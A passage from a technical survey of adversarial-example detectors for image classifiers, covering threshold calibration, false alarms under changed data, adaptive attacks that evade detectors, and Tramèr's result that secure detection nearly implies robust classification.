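All these false-positive rates depend on where the operator sets the threshold. For a 5% target, Yun and colleagues set it at the 950th smallest of 999 benign scores. If a new benign input comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. The detector flags the input only if its score lands in one of the top 50 places, which happens 5% of the time whatever the shape of the score distribution.

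Yun and colleagues attach two conditions. The detector must be complete before it scores the calibration images, so those images cannot also train it. And the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, which says little about any particular one. They drew 100 calibration sets of each size and measured the resulting false-positive rates on the same 5,000 other images:

| Calibration images | Mean false-positive rate | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
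|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points | 7.12% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points | 5.76% |

An operator who sets the threshold with 100 benign images and aims for 5% false alarms could, by bad luck, get 8%. Lower targets need more data. With fewer than 999 benign scores, the rule can guarantee a rate of 0.1% only by flagging nothing, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score in the sample.

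In *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) train a small separate network to give adversarial images a higher average activation than benign ones. They set its threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores of 200 benign images drawn at random from the detector's own training data. A network can fit its training images more closely than new ones, so the false alarm rate on new benign images may be higher than the percentile suggests.

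### When the benign data change

The rank argument fails when new benign inputs come from a different source. If a camera becomes noisier and this raises benign scores, a new benign score is no longer equally likely to take any place in the order and tends to land near the top, where the detector flags it. Yun and colleagues calibrated their detector on clean CIFAR-10 images for a target false-alarm rate of 5%, then changed the benign images in five ways. For each change, they also set a new threshold on images with that change and left the rest of the detector as it was.

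| Change to benign images | False positives, original threshold | False positives, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |

Mild changes in brightness and contrast did no harm. Severe pixelation made the detector flag almost four out of five benign images, which would make it useless in practice. Recalibration brought all five false alarm rates back to between 4.50% and 5.36%.

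Noise can raise the false positive rate by a larger factor when the detection threshold is stricter. In another test, Yun and colleagues added random noise to benign images and kept only those whose predicted class did not change. Noise of up to 8/255 had little effect. At 32/255, a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate produced 17.5%, and one set for 1% produced 12.4%.

To recalibrate, an operator has to notice that conditions have changed and get benign images from the new conditions. Moitra and colleagues also need new images, about 200 of them, to reuse a detector trained on one dataset for another.

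A detector used under mixed conditions also needs calibration data that represents the mixture. Yun and colleagues tested this with a related score that requires the clean original of each image. When they calibrated it only on images with random noise, it flagged 66% of cropped images and 54% of mirrored ones. Calibrating on all three kinds together brought each rate to between 4% and 6%.

The recalibration results give false-positive rates but not the share of attacks the detector still catches at the new thresholds, which could be much lower. Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adversarial scores have the same distribution but with mean 3. A threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false positives and catches 91% of attacks. If pixelation raises the benign mean to 2.44, the false-positive rate rises to 79%, and the operator has to raise the threshold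 to about 4.09 to get back to 5%. Detection stays at 91% if pixelation raises the adversarial scores by the same amount, but drops to 14% if it doesn't change them.

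## Attackers who know about the detector

The detection rates in the comparisons above come from attackers who ignored the detector. An ordinary attack on the target model produces one adversarial input per image. Other alterations of the same image, within the same perturbation budget, may fool the model too, and the detection rate contains no information about them. An adaptive attacker looks for an alteration $\delta$ that meets three conditions at once:

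$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad s(x+\delta) \le \tau, \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $y$ is the true class, $s$ the detector's score and $\tau$ its threshold. Most attacks find misclassified inputs by following the gradient of the model's error. Reconstruction errors, rates and class probabilities have gradients as well, so a detector's score is one more quantity that the same kind of search can try to keep low.

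In their paper on MagNet, Meng and Chen accepted that the defence could itself be fooled. They reasoned that a classifier with MagNet attached is a new classifier, and that adversarial inputs exist for any classifier that falls short of human judgement. When they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with knowledge of the auto-encoder that MagNet uses to reform inputs, every resulting input fooled MagNet.

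### What the developers tested

Other detectors have proved vulnerable too, not just MagNet. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten and concluded that adversarial inputs are much harder to detect than researchers had believed (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, 2017). Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer found that imperceptible changes also defeat detectors that use reconstruction error to recognise AI-generated pictures (*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, 2026).

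The results above for the layer-wise auto-encoders, the prediction-matching auto-encoder, the information-bottleneck rate and the log-odds test all come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their own detector, it caught almost none of the attacks at a 5% false-positive rate.

Aldahdooh and colleagues left adaptive attacks on SFAD to future work. They assumed such attacks would be hard to carry out because SFAD combines the decisions of several classifiers. The assumption is reasonable, but the developers of many detectors that later failed had similar reasons for confidence.

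### Recovery and Logit-layer Testing

Yun and colleagues ran the most detailed recent evaluation. They attacked their combined detector on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-110 as the target model and an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Their measure, system robust accuracy, covers only images that the classifier gets right before the attack. An attack counts as a success if the classifier then gets the image wrong and the detector also accepts it:

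$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1 - P(\text{misclassified and not flagged}) .$$

If 793 of 1,000 such images end up both misclassified and accepted, the robust accuracy is 20.7%.

The main attack was end-to-end, meaning that it followed gradients through the classifier and the detector together. It combined the two goals in a weighted sum, and Yun and colleagues tried three weights for the detector's score. They also paired the detector with an adversarially trained classifier, one that had learned from attacked images with the correct labels. The ranges cover the three weights:

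| False-positive rate | Detector with ordinary classifier | Detector with adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.72–23.39% | 93.32–93.57% |
| 25% | 44.48–54.32% | 93.97–95.40% |
| 50% | 68.53–74.83% | 96.32–97.30% |

For comparison, the same detector with the ordinary classifier handled 99.27% of PGD inputs from an attacker who did not know about the detector, at a 5% false-positive rate. Knowing about the detector therefore let attackers get most of their inputs through.

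The detector still did better than random flagging. If the classifier fails on every attacked image, flagging 5% of inputs at random gives a robust accuracy of 5%, and this detector reached more than 20%. At a 25% false-positive rate, random flagging would give 25%, but the two competing detectors, BEYOND and that of Mao and colleagues, scored 19.45% and 18.97%.

Even the low figures may overstate robust accuracy. In every row of the table, robust accuracy was lowest at the largest weight on the detector's score that Yun and colleagues tried, so a larger weight might have lowered it further. At that weight and a 5% false-positive rate, the result also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 8 points.

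Under a different adaptive attack, Orthogonal-PGD, the detector scored 33.7% at the same budget and false-positive rate, compared with 13.8% for BEYOND and 0% for four older detectors. At a budget of 0.01, less than a third as large, BEYOND did better, scoring 88.4% to the detector's 75.4%. A real attacker can choose the method, so a detector should be judged by its lowest score at each budget.

### What the adversarially trained classifier contributes

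The jump from about 21% to 93% is the most encouraging result in the evaluation, but much of it probably comes from the adversarially trained classifier. At a 25% false-positive rate, pairing BEYOND with the same kind of classifier raised its robust accuracy from 19.45% to 93.20%. Yun and colleagues' detector led BEYOND by 25 points or more with the ordinary classifier, but by only one or two with the adversarially trained one.

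In a separate test, they measured three adversarially trained classifiers under an adaptive attack, with and without the detector:

| Classifier's own robust accuracy | With the detector | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 77.44% | 70.60 |
| 12.71% | 74.57% | 61.86 |
| 55.88% | 83.08% | 27.20 |

A classifier that resists only 7% of attacks does surprisingly well when paired with a detector that performs poorly with an ordinary classifier. Adversarial training may force the attacker to make larger changes inside the network, which the detector then picks up. The attack may also have got stuck before finding adversarial inputs that exist for these classifiers. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, and Yun and colleagues list stronger attacks and more restarts as future work.

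### Whether fooling and hiding conflict

Yun and colleagues offer an explanation for why their detector retains some value. For each of 1,000 inputs on which PGD had already succeeded, they computed the direction that most increases the classifier's error and the direction that most reduces the Recovery Testing score. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The median cosine was −0.762, and 99.8% of the inputs had a negative one. A small step that reduces the Recovery Testing score therefore tends to reduce the classifier's error too, which undoes part of the attack.

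On clean images there was almost no conflict, with a median of −0.031. Logit-layer Testing showed no conflict even on the successful PGD inputs, where its median was 0.088. The evidence for opposing goals therefore comes from only one of the detector's two parts, and from inputs produced by an attack that ignored the detector.

A cosine of −0.762 also allows a compromise between the two goals, because the part of the hiding direction at right angles to the fooling direction has about 65% of the full length ($\sqrt{1 - 0.762^2} \approx 0.65$). The end-to-end attack met both goals on more than three quarters of the images at a 5% false-positive rate, so the conflict makes an attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

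### Deep Latent Defence

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, designed a detector around an adversarially trained classifier. They attached encoders to the early hidden layers, three for handwritten digits and two for the house numbers of SVHN. Each encoder compresses its layer's output to a short code, of 10 numbers for digits and 100 for house numbers. For each code, the detector finds the ten training images with the nearest codes and counts how many belong to a class other than the one the classifier predicted. It flags the input if the total across all encoders is too high.

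The encoders do not learn mainly to reconstruct. A decoder feeds each code back into the classifier, and training rewards the correct class at the end. Zizzo and colleagues had tried including a reconstruction term, but dropped it because an attacker who knew about it could easily satisfy it. In its place, a contrastive loss arranges the codes by class. For two codes at distance $D$ it equals

$$\tfrac12 D^2 \;\text{ for the same class}, \qquad \tfrac12 \max(0,\, 1 - D)^2 \;\text{ for different classes}.$$

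Two codes from different classes add 0.18 to the loss if they are 0.4 apart, and nothing if they are 1 or more apart.

The adaptive test used an attack that fools the classifier and also moves the codes towards the centre of the wrong class. "Robustness" below is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets right or the detector flags. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of misclassified images that the detector flagged. The false-positive rate was about 2% for digits and 10% for house numbers.

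| Dataset and attack | Classifier alone | Robustness with detector | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, PGD | 91.20% | 97.56% | 72% |
| Digits, adaptive | 92.65% | 95.62% | 40% |
| House numbers, PGD | 22.59% | 79.69% | 74% |
| House numbers, Carlini-Wagner | 3.24% | 99.41% | 99% |
| House numbers, adaptive | 28.89% | 51.32% | 32% |

The classifier achieves nearly all of the 95.62% robustness on digits without the detector. On house numbers, the share of errors that the detector catches falls from 74% to 32% when the attacker takes the detector into account. Here too, hiding from the detector makes the attack less effective against the classifier. The adaptive attack fools it on 71% of the images, compared with 77% for PGD.

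The adaptive attack used only the $L_\infty$ measure, and the classifier had been trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses $L_2$ and left the classifier with 3% accuracy on house numbers, so almost all the protection against it came from the detector. An adaptive $L_2$ attack would have tested the detector with little help from the classifier.

### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

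*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved that detection is closer in difficulty to classification than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an input.

A system with a detector is secure around an image $x$ up to a budget $\varepsilon$ if it accepts $x$ and classifies it correctly, and either flags or correctly classifies every altered version within the budget. One can turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects an input. Given an input $\hat{x}$ that an attacker has moved by at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$, the classifier runs the system on $\hat{x}$. If the system accepts $\hat{x}$, the classifier returns the class the system assigns. If the system flags $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and returns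 that input's class.

The search always finds something, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. Whatever input $x'$ it finds must have the right class, since

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon ,$$

and within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ the system accepts only inputs that it classifies correctly. A detector that is secure at 8/255 thus gives a classifier that is secure at 4/255. Error-correcting codes work in the same way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

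The search is hopelessly slow for a neural network, so the construction has no direct practical use. It needs no extra training data, however. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, more than a shortage of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, and that a slow but very robust one would therefore still be a breakthrough. This gives a plausibility check for published detectors. Their figures imply a robust accuracy of at least

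$$1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{miss rate} - \text{classifier's ordinary error rate} ,$$

which one can compare with the best known classifier at half the budget. Of 14 detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any then known. These five rows cover detectors that have appeared in earlier comparisons:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
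|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| NIC | ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| LID | MNIST, $L_2$ 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, $L_2$ 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Log-odds test | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The figures are implausible mainly because most developers tested only a few fixed attacks. An adaptive test can also be too weak. Jayaram Raghuram and colleagues reported missing at most 5% of adaptive attacks on handwritten digits, when attackers could change an image by more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change could usually submit a picture of another digit.

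A detector that passes the check may still be insecure. SFAD passes because it misses so many PGD inputs. Its result for PGD at a budget of 0.05 implies about 37%, well below the best classifiers at similar budgets. Yun and colleagues' results for a zero-knowledge AutoAttack at 8/255 imply at least 78%, just under the best classifier's 79%, but their end-to-end attack left about 21%.

The same arithmetic would give roughly 81% for their adversarially trained system if its accuracy on clean images were as high as the ordinary classifier's 92.5%. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat, so the real figure is probably lower. Such a result is possible, but it would put a network with 1.73 million parameters close to the best robust classifier of 2021.

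### What the reduction leaves possible

Secure detection may still be possible under Tramèr's theorem, because an efficient detector could exist even where every equally robust classifier is too slow to run. The theorem also allows a system with detection to withstand twice the perturbation budget. Defences with mathematical guarantees show almost exactly this ratio on CIFAR-10. A certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified system with detection reached 37% at 8/255.

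The proof needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, but the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels the attacker may overwrite, violates it. Jailbreaks fit the theorem's assumptions even less, since the attacker can rewrite the whole prompt.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) formally defines defence by detection and defence by mitigation. The revised paper, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), shows that with a quadratic gap between the attacker's and the defender's computing resources, every learnable classification task has either a defence or a transferable attack, one that fools all defenders in a class. The result does not establish which of the two exists for a task such as recognising photographs.

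### Attackers with partial knowledge

Worst-case tests may be too pessimistic for ordinary use. NIST's example of cropped and blurred phishing pages suggests that many attackers never compute a gradient. In some applications, an attack is unlikely, or a safeguard outside the model, such as a second check on a payment, is cheaper than a robust classifier. Operators in these cases could reasonably give more weight to the zero-knowledge results.

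Attacks can still succeed when the attacker does not know about the detector. MagNet did well against zero-knowledge attacks that kept the $L_2$ distance small, but *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) notes that it was less effective against EAD attacks, which favour a small $L_1$ distance (the sum of the sizes of all the changes). SFAD missed most PGD attacks computed on substitute models by attackers who knew neither the detector nor the target model's weights.

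Secrecy is also hard to rely on. The code for SFAD is public, as is Seldon's version of the prediction-matching auto-encoder. Cryptographers normally assume that an opponent knows the whole method except for a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) apply this principle to classifiers in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, and do not consider an attacker who has the key. Assuming that the key stays secret is reasonable for a company that can protect its trained weights on a server, but less so for a detector inside a phone or a car, because the attacker may own the device.

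Meng and Chen tried something similar with MagNet. They trained several auto-encoders, with a penalty for similarity between them, and picked one at random at run time. Classification accuracy was 80% against an attacker who knew the design but not the trained parameters, and zero against one who knew everything. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the system picks again at random each time, the probability that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The random choice therefore helps most when the operator limits repeated attempts.

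### Higher costs or hidden gradients

A defence can also look strong only because of gradient obfuscation (or gradient masking), as the information-bottleneck classifiers did. Vakanski (2024), in *Lecture 7 Defenses against Evasion Attacks*, distinguishes exploding or vanishing gradients, shattered gradients (broken up by non-smooth steps), and random gradients.

Both detectors with detailed adaptive tests contain a step without useful gradients. Yun and colleagues' detector ranks an input's scores against those of benign inputs, and Deep Latent Defence counts neighbours. In each case, the researchers used a smooth substitute for the step in their own attack. Without one, the attack might have failed for lack of useful gradients, even if the detector was not secure.

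Yun and colleagues also ran SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients, to check for gradient masking. With 1,000 queries per image, it reduced the undefended classifier's robust accuracy to 5.54%, while the system with the detector kept 97.62%. But SimBA queried only the classifier, not the detector's score, so it was in effect another zero-knowledge attack and cannot show whether the detector's own gradients were misleading.

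Noise at test time makes attacks harder, though perhaps not by much. The log-odds test averages its score over noisy copies of the input, which steadies the score but also makes it predictable for an attacker, who needs more computation but faces little uncertainty. With fewer copies, the score would be harder to predict but also less reliable for the defender. SFAD may not get even this added protection, because its noise layer is inactive at test time by default.

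Tramèr lists denoising, compression and randomness among the simple approaches known to be ineffective at making classifiers robust. The paper cited for this, by Warren He and colleagues (2017), is subtitled *Ensembles of Weak Defenses Are Not Strong*, which is a warning for any detector that relies on combining parts. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar theorem could cover randomness at test time.

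Direct evidence on whether combining detection scores helps is mixed. Under Orthogonal-PGD, at a budget of 8/255 and a 5% false-positive rate, Yun and colleagues' combined detector had 33.7% robust accuracy, while each of its two scores alone had about 17%. Under the end-to-end attack at a 50% false-positive rate, adding Logit-layer Testing, which had 46.5% robust accuracy alone, to Recovery Testing lowered robust accuracy from 75.6% to 68.5%.

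SFAD's three tests might likewise force an attacker to satisfy more conditions, but on CIFAR-10, successful PGD inputs pass the mismatch test nearly every time, even though the attack isn't designed to evade it.
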